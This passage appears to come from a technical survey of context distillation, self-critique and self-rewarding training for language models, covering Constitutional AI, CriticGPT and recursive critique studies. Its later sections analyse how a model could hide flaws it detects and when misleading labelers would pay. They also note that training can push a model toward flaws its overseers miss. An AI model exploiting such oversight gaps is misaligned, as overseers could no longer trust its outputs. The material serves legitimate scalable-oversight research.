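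The network with the full solution in its context could in principle follow the same procedure. The researchers prove that a slightly larger Transformer can identify the current subproblem in the full text and ignore the rest. But the network can also learn an easier rule that happens to work in training. To test this, they built a training set in which a number deep inside each solution always matched the final answer, then broke the match in the test. The accuracy of the network with the full solution fell from 100% to 7.0%, and 92.7% of its answers copied that number. The network with separate contexts couldn't access the number and scored 87.3%.

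The study used small networks on an artificial task, and the worked solutions supplied the decomposition, so it doesn't show that a language model would find good subproblems on its own. It does give a reason to keep the copies in an amplification tree from seeing each other's work. A model distilled from such a tree loses this protection, because it receives the whole question and can use any pattern that happens to predict the amplified answer.

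## Training slow, assisted answers into the model's weights

Developers often get better answers from a language model by adding text to its input, such as instructions, examples or a page of working. Context distillation trains the model to behave the same way without that text. The model that sees the text is the teacher and the one that doesn't is the student, though both often start from the same weights.

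### The objective

Let x be a question, y an output and c the extra context, which may be a prompt, a set of rules or reasoning that the model has just written. The teacher gives the output y a probability p(y | c, x), and the student gives it q(y | x). Training adjusts q to minimize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y | c, x) log[p(y | c, x) / q(y | x)].

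The divergence is zero only when the student gives every output the same probability as the teacher. If the teacher stays fixed, minimizing the divergence is equivalent to maximizing the average of log q(y | x) over outputs sampled from the teacher. Developers can therefore sample answers from the teacher, delete c, and train the student to predict those answers from x alone. In the long multiplication example, x is 384 × 19, c contains the partial products 5,700 and 1,596, and y is 7,296. Distillation in iterated amplification is thus a kind of context distillation in which copies of the model help write c.

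When the teacher writes the training text, the student practises only on partial answers that the teacher would produce. Once trained, the student has to continue its own text, which may already contain a mistake the teacher wouldn't have made. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) gives this as a reason why students trained on the teacher's samples can do worse than expected. On-policy distillation avoids the problem by having the student write the text without seeing c. The teacher, which does see c, supplies its probabilities for the next token at each point, so the student can learn what the teacher would have written after the student's mistakes. This matters most for long outputs, since little text can follow a mistake in a four-digit answer.

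Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, minimize

E_{y∼q} [(1/|y|) Σₜ D(q(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p(· | c, x, y₍<t₎))],

where |y| is the number of tokens in the student's output and y₍<t₎ is the part before token t. They also reverse the order of p and q, which changes the kind of error that training penalizes most. Suppose the teacher gives two answers a probability of 50% each, and the student gives them 99% and 1%. The original divergence is about 1.61, because the student has almost ruled out an answer that the teacher often gives. The reversed one is only about 0.64, because nearly everything the student writes is acceptable to the teacher. A small student that can't copy the teacher's whole range of answers can therefore settle on a few good ones. Who writes the text and which divergence to use are separate choices, as *Learning from Interaction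 Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) sets them out.

### From a long prompt to hidden working

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used context distillation to make a language model act as a helpful assistant. The researchers wrote a prompt containing 14 invented conversations. Its 4,600 words took up more than half of the text the model could process at once. They trained a new model to make the same predictions without the prompt as the original model made with it. This worked better than fine-tuning on the conversations, which would have taught the model to expect more text like them.

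The researchers expected prompts to be limited because a prompt may only get a model to imitate some mixture of its training data, in which case the model would never do better than that data. Iterated amplification requires the teacher to produce answers that the student couldn't give before, not just answers in a different tone or manner.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, extended the method to step-by-step working. The teacher writes out its working and then its answer, a program deletes the working, and the student learns to predict the answer alone. They trained a small language model, T5-small, on 500 additions with the working shown, and this teacher got 93% of eight-digit additions right. The student's accuracy without working rose from 0% to 95%, and leaving out the working cut the number of tokens to an eighth. Two other ways of training on worked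 and direct answers reached 72% and 61%.

The same idea worked much less well on a model with 11 billion parameters, whose accuracy when answering eight-digit additions directly rose only from 1% to 17%. To keep the model from forgetting how to follow instructions, Snell and colleagues mixed the 10,000 addition examples with more than 65,000 examples of other tasks. The model also improved from 17% to 30% on simple word problems about adding two numbers, so some of what it learned carried over to another kind of question.

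Snell and colleagues also saw a student learn an easier rule than the one they intended. They trained a model to carry out a task when given the task's number, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. Each task came with its own kind of input, such as film reviews or news articles, and the student partly relied on the kind of input instead of the number. Given the wrong number, it still scored 61% on the task that usually went with the input. Mixing the inputs across tasks during training reduced this to 16%.

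### Training on the majority answer

In Snell and colleagues' addition experiment, people supplied the examples from which the teacher learned to show its working. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, relied more heavily on the model's existing ability. They used PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, and a handful of worked examples in the prompt. The method had three steps:

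1. The model wrote 32 chains of reasoning for each training question, each ending in an answer.
2. A program found the most common answer and kept every chain that reached it.
3. The researchers trained the model on the kept chains, and also on the same questions with the answer alone.

Nobody checked whether the most common answer was correct, but when it was wrong, fewer chains usually agreed on it. Each agreeing chain became a training example, so an answer reached by 9 chains had less influence on training than one reached by 30.

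The table compares the model's direct answers with the vote it learned from. GSM8K contains school math word problems, and DROP contains questions about a passage, many of which require arithmetic. ARC and OpenBookQA test science and common sense. In the two ANLI sets, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another.

| Accuracy (%) | Direct answer before training | Vote before training | Direct answer after training |
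|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 17.9 | 74.4 | 32.2 |
| DROP | 60.0 | 78.2 | 71.7 |
| ARC | 87.1 | 88.7 | 87.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 84.4 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| ANLI-A2 | 55.8 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| ANLI-A3 | 55.8 | 63.4 | 66.9 |

On the last three tests, one direct answer from the trained model was at least as accurate as the original model's vote across many chains of reasoning. On GSM8K, training closed only about a quarter of the gap between the direct answer and the vote. When the model could still write out its reasoning, a single chain scored 73.5% after training, up from 56.5% and almost equal to the original vote.

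Training on reasoning chains also improved the model's accuracy when it answered directly, without writing out its reasoning. Direct accuracy on GSM8K was 32.2% when the training data included the chains and 23.6% when it contained only answers. Training on questions that the model had written itself, starting from ten real ones, raised single-chain accuracy to 66.2%.

In terms of the five conditions, copies of the model produced the targets without an external check, and the researchers then trained the model on them. But they did this only once, on questions whose answers people already knew, and each copy attempted the whole question instead of dividing it up. *Semantic Voting* (2025) points out that voting also needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

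### Which slow methods could be distilled

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tested distillation on four slow methods. The title borrows the psychologists' terms for slow, deliberate thought and fast, automatic thought. All the experiments used Llama-2-70B-chat, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, as both teacher and student. The slow methods were:

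- Rephrase and Respond, in which the model first rewrites a question more fully and then answers the new version.
- System 2 Attention, in which it first removes irrelevant or biased material from the question.
- Branch-Solve-Merge, used here to compare two answers to a user's request. The model lists criteria, scores the answers on each criterion in a separate call, and averages the scores.
- Chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step before answering.

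The researchers discarded the intermediate text and trained the model on the final answers. They had no correct answers to check these against, so they filtered them by consistency. For most tasks, they sampled the slow method several times and took the majority answer. For Branch-Solve-Merge, they kept a comparison only if the same answer won in both orders.

| Method and task | Ordinary answer (%) | Slow method (%) | Distilled model (%) |
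|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining the last letters of words | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Rephrase and Respond, tracking coin flips | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| System 2 Attention, questions containing a biased hint | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge, agreement with human judges | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| Chain of thought, GSM8K | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

Branch-Solve-Merge is the closest of the four to iterated amplification, because it splits a judgement into parts and gives each part to a separate call. It used about 2,100 tokens per comparison, while the distilled model used four and agreed with people more often. The distilled model's verdict depended on the order of the answers in 12% of cases, compared with 30% for Branch-Solve-Merge. The consistency filter probably explains much of this difference, since it removed the comparisons in which order had changed Branch-Solve-Merge's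 verdict. On MT-bench, a different set of comparisons, agreement was 28.1% for the ordinary model, 64.5% for Branch-Solve-Merge and 72.4% for the distilled model.

More than half of the gain on the last-letter task, where accuracy rose from 30% to 98%, came from training on voted answers. When Yu and colleagues trained the model on a majority vote over its ordinary answers, without any rephrasing, accuracy still reached 69.5%. Training on the slow method without the vote gave 87.5%. But on the coin-flip task, distilling the ordinary answers gave only 54.5%, slightly worse than no training.

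The methods that distilled well mostly help a model understand what a question asks or what to pay attention to. For example, a model can learn to ignore a biased hint without first writing a cleaned-up version of the question. Distillation made no progress on the mathematics problems, which require several calculations, each using the result of the one before.

### Teaching a model to reason about written rules

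*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) kept the reasoning in the training data. The researchers wanted to train a written safety policy into the company's o-series reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They gave a reasoning model a request and the relevant part of the policy, and asked it to work out how the policy applied. A second model, which could also see the policy, scored the results, and the researchers kept the better ones. They then deleted the policy from the input and trained the model to produce both the reasoning and the answer. A later reinforcement learning stage also used a model that judged answers against the policy.

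The trained model recalls the relevant rules in its reasoning without being shown them. OpenAI reported that the models became better at resisting attempts to trick them into harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. Nobody had to write example answers. In this experiment, c is the policy, and people's judgement enters through its text. This makes the overseer easy to consult, but the judge can apply only what the policy's writers included or what a model infers from it. OpenAI chose not to score the chain of thought during reinforcement learning because this might have taught the model to write misleading reasoning.

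The method is context distillation followed by reinforcement learning. It doesn't break questions into a tree of subquestions. People could also read the policy and judge an ordinary request themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would apply rules to a case too complicated for its overseers to judge.

### Learning from the student's own text

Ye and colleagues applied on-policy distillation to lessons that a model had written for itself. After solving a problem, the model wrote down lessons that might help with other problems. A program joined the lessons from different problems into one long context, and the researchers trained a student model to work without that context. For mathematics, the model wrote its lessons without seeing correct answers. The researchers also distilled prompts that earlier researchers had optimized for medical questions and for recognizing abusive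 text.

| Model and task | No context (%) | Context in the prompt (%) | Trained on teacher's text (%) | Trained on own text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 75.0 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Frozen Lake | 6.3 | 20.2 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, abusive text | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |

Scores on Frozen Lake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole, varied by several points depending on which lessons the researchers used, so the difference between the last two columns isn't reliable for that task. The difference was clearer for medical questions, and the two methods were about equal for abusive text. Students trained on their own text also kept more of their general ability to follow instructions. On a separate test of that ability, the Frozen Lake student trained on its own text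 stayed close to the original 67.3%, while the one trained on the teacher's text fell to 65.1%.

The trained models outperformed the same model with the context in its prompt. A student can therefore do better than its teacher even when the teacher has extra information, as with several of Yu and colleagues' methods. But the mathematics students could still use up to 16,384 tokens for their reasoning and answer. They also learned general advice about solving problems, which is much easier than learning the solution to each one.

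*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) compares this method with three others from the same year. In all four, a copy of the model that has extra information (the teacher) trains a copy that doesn't (the student). Of the other three methods, one gives the teacher a reference solution, another gives it an expert's demonstration, and the third gives it feedback on the student's own attempt. A teacher that sees the reference solution relies on an external check. Some of these methods freeze the teacher. In others, the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's, much like the averaged copy of X that helped with the 2018 puzzles.

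### Improvement without better answers

In iterated amplification, the model is supposed to improve because it trains on better answers than it would give on its own. Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) found in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* that a model can improve without such answers. They had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed empty answers and one-line stubs, and trained the model on the rest without running any of the code or consulting a correct solution.

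On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the open model Qwen3-30B-Instruct went from solving 42.4% of the problems to 55.3%. Five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 points. For most of them the gains were largest on medium or hard problems.

The paper proposes an explanation based on how a model chooses each token. At temperature T, the model picks token v with probability proportional to p(v)^(1/T). Raising T from 1 to 2 turns odds of 100 to 1 into odds of 10 to 1, so unlikely tokens come up more often. At some points in a program only one token is correct, while at others, such as the start of a function, several approaches could work. A low temperature avoids mistakes where only one token is correct, but it makes the model try the same approach every time. A high temperature lets the model try different approaches but causes more mistakes.

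Zhang and colleagues at Apple adjusted the temperature when sampling the training solutions and usually excluded the least likely tokens. Training on these samples makes implausible tokens rarer and the probabilities of plausible ones more even. The model can then vary its approach with less risk of a syntax error. Adjusting the original model's temperature never raised its score above 43.5%, so most of the gain required training.

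They also tried sampling at a temperature of 2 with no tokens excluded. About 62% of the resulting solutions contained no usable code, and many ended in a jumble of languages. A model trained on them still reached 48.1% in the best setting they found, almost six points higher than before the training, so correct solutions can't be the main cause of the improvement.

This makes it harder to interpret any experiment in which a model improves after training on amplified answers, because some of the improvement might have come from training on the model's ordinary outputs. Only a comparison like Yu and colleagues' last-letter test can separate the two effects. Training on ordinary outputs doesn't always help, though. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training on a model's unfiltered outputs can make it worse, but that models improved in several fields when they checked their own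 solutions before training on them. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) found gains that continued over several rounds when programs had to pass a strict test before the model trained on them, but that test is external to the model.

### Trees too large for one call

If every question in a tree splits into two and the tree is 30 levels deep, amplification requires more than a billion calls to the model. A model trained to answer directly needs only one pass through its layers for each token, however large the tree that produced the training label.

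A model can sometimes learn to give the slow, assisted answer in a single direct call because the problem has a shortcut, such as repeated doubling in permutation powering. No such shortcut exists in general. Yang, Srebro and Li proved that a model that calls itself, with unlimited recursion and no mistakes, can solve any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. The work in one direct call to a fixed network grows only polynomially with the length of the question. By the time hierarchy theorem, some exponential-time problems have no polynomial-time solution, so a single direct call must sometimes be wrong on them, no matter how much training data the model gets.

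An imperfect copy may still be useful. Evans and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which trains a network to approximate the results of searching an enormous tree of possible moves. The network alone plays chess and Go well by human standards, though not perfectly, and it plays much better when it can also search during the game.

Distillation can fail even on school mathematics, long before a tree becomes exponentially large. In Yu and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, a chain of reasoning took about 270 tokens and the distilled model's answer took 18. After training on 7,461 question-answer pairs, the model scored 7%. Wrong labels may have contributed, since only 57% of the voted answers used as labels were correct. But the model scored far below that, so it had not learned a general way to solve the problems.

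How developers remove the worked steps seems to matter. Bai, Pres and colleagues' small networks learned four-digit multiplication only when the steps disappeared gradually from the training data. Yu and colleagues cite similar work on reasoning, in which removing the steps a few at a time helped greatly but still did not match a model that wrote them out. Snell and colleagues' success with addition is consistent with this, because each digit of a sum depends on only two digits and a carry, while the middle digits of a product depend on many pairs of digits.

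Developers can also let the student write out its reasoning, as Huang and colleagues did when they compressed a vote into a single chain. This fails when the teacher found its answer by trial and error. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested cryptarithms, puzzles in which symbols stand for hidden digits. A solver has to try assignments, notice contradictions and go back. Every base model in the study failed to learn this from written examples. In the runs with the lowest training loss, the model predicted the next token of the examples almost perfectly but solved only 1% to 7% of new puzzles. The paper attributes this to models copying the form of a search, including verdicts that a branch has failed, without doing the work behind the verdicts. The training loss didn't reveal the problem because it measured each prediction after correct text, and the search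 failed when the model had to continue from its own text.

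## Models that critique and revise their own answers

A model can write a draft answer, criticize it and revise it, and developers can then train a model to give the revised answer straight away. This is a form of context distillation in which the draft and the criticism are the extra text that the model learns to do without. The amplification comes from reviewing the whole answer rather than from splitting the question into subquestions. This can work only if judging an answer is easier than producing a good one, because otherwise the model would miss the flaws in its own draft.

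### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this method at Anthropic to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. They started from a model that human feedback had taught only to be helpful, so it would assist with harmful requests too. They also wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution". The revision stage had five steps:

1. The helpful model answers a request designed to provoke a harmful answer.
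2. A program draws one of the principles at random and asks the model to criticize its answer by that principle.
3. The model rewrites the answer in light of the critique.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with newly drawn principles until there are four revisions.
5. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the requests and revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

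They used 182,831 harmful requests, more than three quarters of them written by a model. The invented exchange below shows which text the fine-tuned model learns from.

| Step | Text | Training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Request | How can I read my sister's private messages? | Yes |
| Draft | Wait until she is asleep and unlock the phone with her finger. | No |
| Principle | Point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in the answer. | No |
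| Critique | The answer helps someone to invade another person's privacy. | No |
| Revision | Reading them secretly would break her trust and may be illegal. If you are worried about her, ask her how she is. | Yes |

In the comparison stage, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each harmful request. A separate feedback model, usually a pretrained language model, takes both answers and a randomly drawn principle and estimates how likely each answer is to be the less harmful. For example, it might compare a flat refusal with the revision in the table and give the revision a probability of 70%. The request, the two answers and the 70% become a training example for a preference model, which works like the reward model in the book experiment. Bai and colleagues mixed these examples with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to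 get high scores from the preference model.

In the revision stage, the extra calls for critiques and revisions are the amplification, and the fine-tuning is the distillation. In the comparison stage, the feedback model judges answers using an extra call and a written principle, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to satisfy such judgements directly. The overseer is the list of principles plus a few worked examples. As in *Deliberative Alignment*, a model decides how the written rules apply to each answer. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way.

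In the final test, paid workers judged this assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison probably favoured the new method, because the older labels came from workers who had often rewarded evasive refusals, while the workers in the final test had instructions to prefer answers that explained the assistant's objection. Too much reinforcement learning made the assistant scold users or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

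In large models, revisions written after a critique scored about the same for harmlessness as revisions written without one, and only small models clearly benefited from the critiques. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. In one published example about stealing from a grocery store, the model wrote in the fourth critique that the answer might be too intense for young children, although the request had nothing to do with children. Even so, the first revision removed most of the harmful content. The improvement therefore seems to have come mainly from the instruction to rewrite the answer harmlessly rather than from the critiques.

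### Why one pass is not a loop

Bai and colleagues ran each stage once. They did not use the fine-tuned model to critique and revise new drafts, or the model trained with reinforcement learning to judge new comparisons. The four revisions do not count as four rounds, because the model was not trained between them.

The comparison stage does use the improved, fine-tuned model to write the pairs of answers. But the feedback model that judges them stays the same, so, unlike in iterated amplification, a better model does not lead to better training targets. Bai and colleagues left repeated training to future work. They had in mind collecting new comparisons so that the preference model keeps up with the assistant's changing answers. This would make the training a loop, but it would not necessarily improve the model that judges the answers.

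Constitutional AI also fails the condition that the task be too hard for the overseer without help. People can tell without help that the draft in the table is harmful, and the final test relied on people making such judgements.

### Whether critiques help people find flaws

For critiques to help people supervise a model on harder tasks, people would have to notice more flaws with them than without them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested this at OpenAI with summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They trained a model to imitate people's summaries and critiques of summaries. Labelers then looked for flaws in new summaries, alone or with up to eight critiques from the model. People had written some of these summaries to be misleading, each with a flaw that was hard to spot.

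| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws that labelers found | 27% | 45% |
| Labelers' critiques that the misleading summaries' authors judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The planted flaws are the best evidence here, because labelers who see a list of critiques may accept wrong ones. Assisted labelers found many more of these flaws, and the share of valid critiques hardly fell. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but labelers also found more of the serious ones. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the task wasn't hard. It took labelers up to about ten minutes, so the result doesn't show that critiques help with work that people couldn't judge at all.

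Their model could also use its own critiques to improve its summaries, but only at larger sizes and when using the best of several critiques. Generating several direct rewrites and keeping the best appeared to work at least as well for a similar amount of computation. This is consistent with the result from Constitutional AI that large models revised about as well without a critique.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not mention

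A model that can tell an answer is wrong may not be able to explain the problem to a person. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by sampling two answers to the same question and choosing between them in two ways. In the first, the model estimated how likely each answer was to contain a flaw, and the researchers kept the one with the lower estimate. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, a person judged how valid and serious the critiques were, and the researchers kept the answer with the weaker critique. If the model's estimates pick better answers than its critiques do, the model is detecting flaws that its critiques don't explain.

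Choosing an answer by a model's estimates or by its critiques beat choosing at random, except on tasks that the model couldn't do at all. In these experiments, judging answers was easier than producing them. Choosing by estimates gave better summaries than choosing by critiques, and the difference was about the same for small and large models. Estimates also worked better on logic problems. Critiques worked better on addition and reading comprehension, perhaps because a program with access to the correct answers removed false critiques, while nothing corrected the estimates.

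The model might leave things unsaid that aren't flaws in the summary, such as recognizing the writing style of a labeler whose summaries it has learned are often poor. Still, an overseer who relies on critiques would miss any real flaw that the model detects but doesn't state. Saunders and colleagues also doubt that judging is easier for every task. To evaluate a plan for climate change, a person might ask for help with a complex economic question whose answer might depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

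### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied critiques of computer code instead of summaries. Contractors for OpenAI inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then rated critiques of the altered programs. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

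CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each program. On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported more trivial or nonexistent problems than people did. Reviewers who edited its critiques wrote more complete reviews than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT did.

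The raters knew which bug a good critique should mention, but an overseer of new code wouldn't. When the researchers trained critics without the altered programs, the results were much worse. They suspect that raters agreed less about which critique was better without a known bug to refer to. Judging a critique can therefore be hard too, at least when nobody knows what is wrong with the program.

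McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the answer's rating. Contractors who rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique gave such low ratings 6% of the time. The first group contains only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, so some of the difference may come from those answers being worse, rather than from critiques helping people judge better. Either effect would be useful for cleaning up training data.

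### Critiques of critiques

People who can't judge an answer might still be able to judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) starts by testing this without any AI. Some of the 32 participants answered multiple-choice exam questions. Others read two of these answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Another person then read both answers and two critiques before answering.

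Each level takes more work than the one below it. A critique of critiques first requires two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much effort as five separate answers. The table therefore includes majority votes that use the same total effort. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Exam | One answer | One critique | One critique of critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
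|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil service | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rose at each level, and in four of the five exams people also needed less time for a critique of critiques than for an answer. But each exam had only 64 questions, and the advantage over a vote among critiques was always less than three questions. Much of the improvement may come from combining several people's work. Wen and colleagues added one more level for two of the exams, which raised accuracy to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics.

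They then had people judge answers and critiques written by Qwen2.5 models on questions that were too hard for most of the participants.

| Test and model size | Model alone | Person alone | Person judging answers | Person judging critiques | Person judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
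| English, 7 billion | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72 billion | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People who saw the model's work nearly always did better than the model's first answers, which supports using critiques for oversight. The evidence for adding critiques of critiques is weak. In three of the four settings, people did worse with them than with critiques, though most of these differences amount to only a few questions. Wen and colleagues also left out every question that a model always got right or always got wrong. An overseer most needs to resist a model on the questions it always gets wrong, so the results may make oversight look easier than it is.

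### Self-correction without outside feedback

Wen and colleagues also had models criticize their own answers, with no people involved. In most cases, neither the critiques nor the critiques of critiques were more accurate than the first answers. The table gives the percentage of the model's critiques that ended with the right answer on harder questions, which a model had answered correctly less than 70% of the time.

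| Two answers that the model had to judge | Gemma2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3 | 98.4 |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3 | 55.5 |
| Both wrong | 13.6 | 1.1 |

When choosing between one right and one wrong answer, Qwen did barely better than the 50% expected by chance, and Gemma did worse. Two further levels of critique left both models at about 50%. When both answers were wrong, Qwen almost never noticed this and found the right one. Saunders and colleagues had better results with older models, possibly because they had trained them on thousands of human-written critiques, whereas Wen and colleagues used models without this training.

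Researchers had disagreed about self-correction for some time. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) described a model's feedback on its own work as particularly useful when outside feedback is scarce. Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* reported that models of the time could not improve their reasoning without outside feedback. It also recommended comparing self-correction with a vote among several answers, since a draft, a critique and a revision take as many model calls as three separate answers.

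Another survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), sorts experiments by where the feedback comes from and by whether the first answer was the best the model could give. If an instruction appears only in the request for a revision, the model may improve just because it has now been given the full instructions. Constitutional AI works this way, since the helpful model writes its draft without seeing any principle. That doesn't matter for training a harmless assistant, but it makes the revisions poor evidence that a model can find its own mistakes. *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) studied moral questions, which are close to the subject of Constitutional AI, and found that models couldn't use even helpful feedback effectively.

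Some evidence from 2026 is more favourable, such as the gains from self-checked solutions in *Self-Verified Distillation*. To filter solutions, a model only has to reject bad ones more often than good ones, and it doesn't have to explain what is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) test these two abilities separately in *FindTheFlaws*, using expert-checked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. A model must first classify a solution as flawed or not, then identify the error an expert found. Some programming items contain an argument that correctly rejects a program but for the wrong reason. Scoring only the verdict would count that argument as a success, although it would mislead anyone trying to fix the program.

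Recchia and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and found that their ability to criticize solutions varied widely. The models that failed in Wen and colleagues' experiment were much smaller and older than the strongest models of 2026, so newer models may not fail in the same way.

### How much a critique has to help

Critiques can be unreliable and still be useful for training, as long as they make the labels somewhat better than they would have been. This is similar to Christiano and colleagues' argument that ten copies of a model need only do slightly better than one. Saunders and colleagues note that a model can help labelers even if some of its critiques are invalid, provided there aren't so many invalid ones that they waste the labelers' time.

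A simple calculation with their figures shows how an unreliable critic can change what training rewards. Suppose a misleading summary earns the model a reward b if the labeler misses the flaw and costs it a penalty L if the labeler finds it. If labelers find the flaw with probability p, misleading them pays on average when

(1 − p)b > pL.

When labelers catch 27% of flaws, the penalty must be at least 2.7 times the reward to remove the incentive to write misleading summaries. When they catch 45%, a penalty of about 1.2 times the reward is enough.

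This argument works less well if labelers and critics always miss the same kinds of flaw. The calculation uses one value of p for every flaw, but reinforcement learning can push a model towards the flaws with the lowest p. Saunders and colleagues warn that if a model can write good answers but can't explain what is wrong with worse ones, training against its critiques will produce answers that only look good. A critic trained together with the answering model, as theirs was, may be especially likely to miss the same flaws as that model.

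Critiques also have to lower the ratings of bad answers more than those of good ones. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, assistance added about 0.34 valid critiques per summary and about 0.16 invalid ones. In an earlier trial, labelers compared two answers, the kind of judgment that training from human feedback usually relies on. Critiques written by people made the comparisons significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from chance.

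McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would be to train one coding model on labels from contractors with a critic and another on labels from contractors without one, then compare the models' code. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model.

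## Models that supply their own rewards

In Constitutional AI, the model that compared answers stayed the same throughout, so getting better at answering never improved the judgements. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) removed this limit by having the model score its own answers. Each round produces a new model, which writes and scores the answers for the next round.

### The self-rewarding loop

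Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, an open language model, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They added 1,630 examples of scoring. A model had written these scores and the reasons for them, and the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings of the same answers. They called the resulting model M₁. Each round then had four steps:

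1. A language model writes new requests in the style of the human-written ones.
2. The current model writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, three times, and a program averages the scores.
4. The program pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and the researchers train the model to prefer the first.

The method allows the model being trained to write the requests too, but in the main experiments a fixed model wrote them to save time.

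The rubric gives one point each for relevance, for covering a substantial part of the question, for usefulness, for a clear and complete answer, and for expert quality. A model trained only on the human-written answers ranked 65.1% of pairs as people did when it added up points this way, but only 26.6% when it had to choose one of five descriptions of quality. Without the scoring examples, the model gave most answers a 4, which left few usable pairs, and the later models did much worse.

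### Training on pairs

The researchers trained on the pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a way to learn from preferences without reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out how DPO combines the two stages of the book experiment, which were training a reward model r and then adjusting a model π to earn high rewards while staying close to its starting point π₀. The best possible π for a given reward has an exact form:

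π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where β sets the strength of the pull towards π₀, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

The usual model of preferences says that the answer y₁ beats y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. If y₁ is the preferred answer and y₂ the rejected one, training can therefore minimize

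−log σ(β log[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)]),

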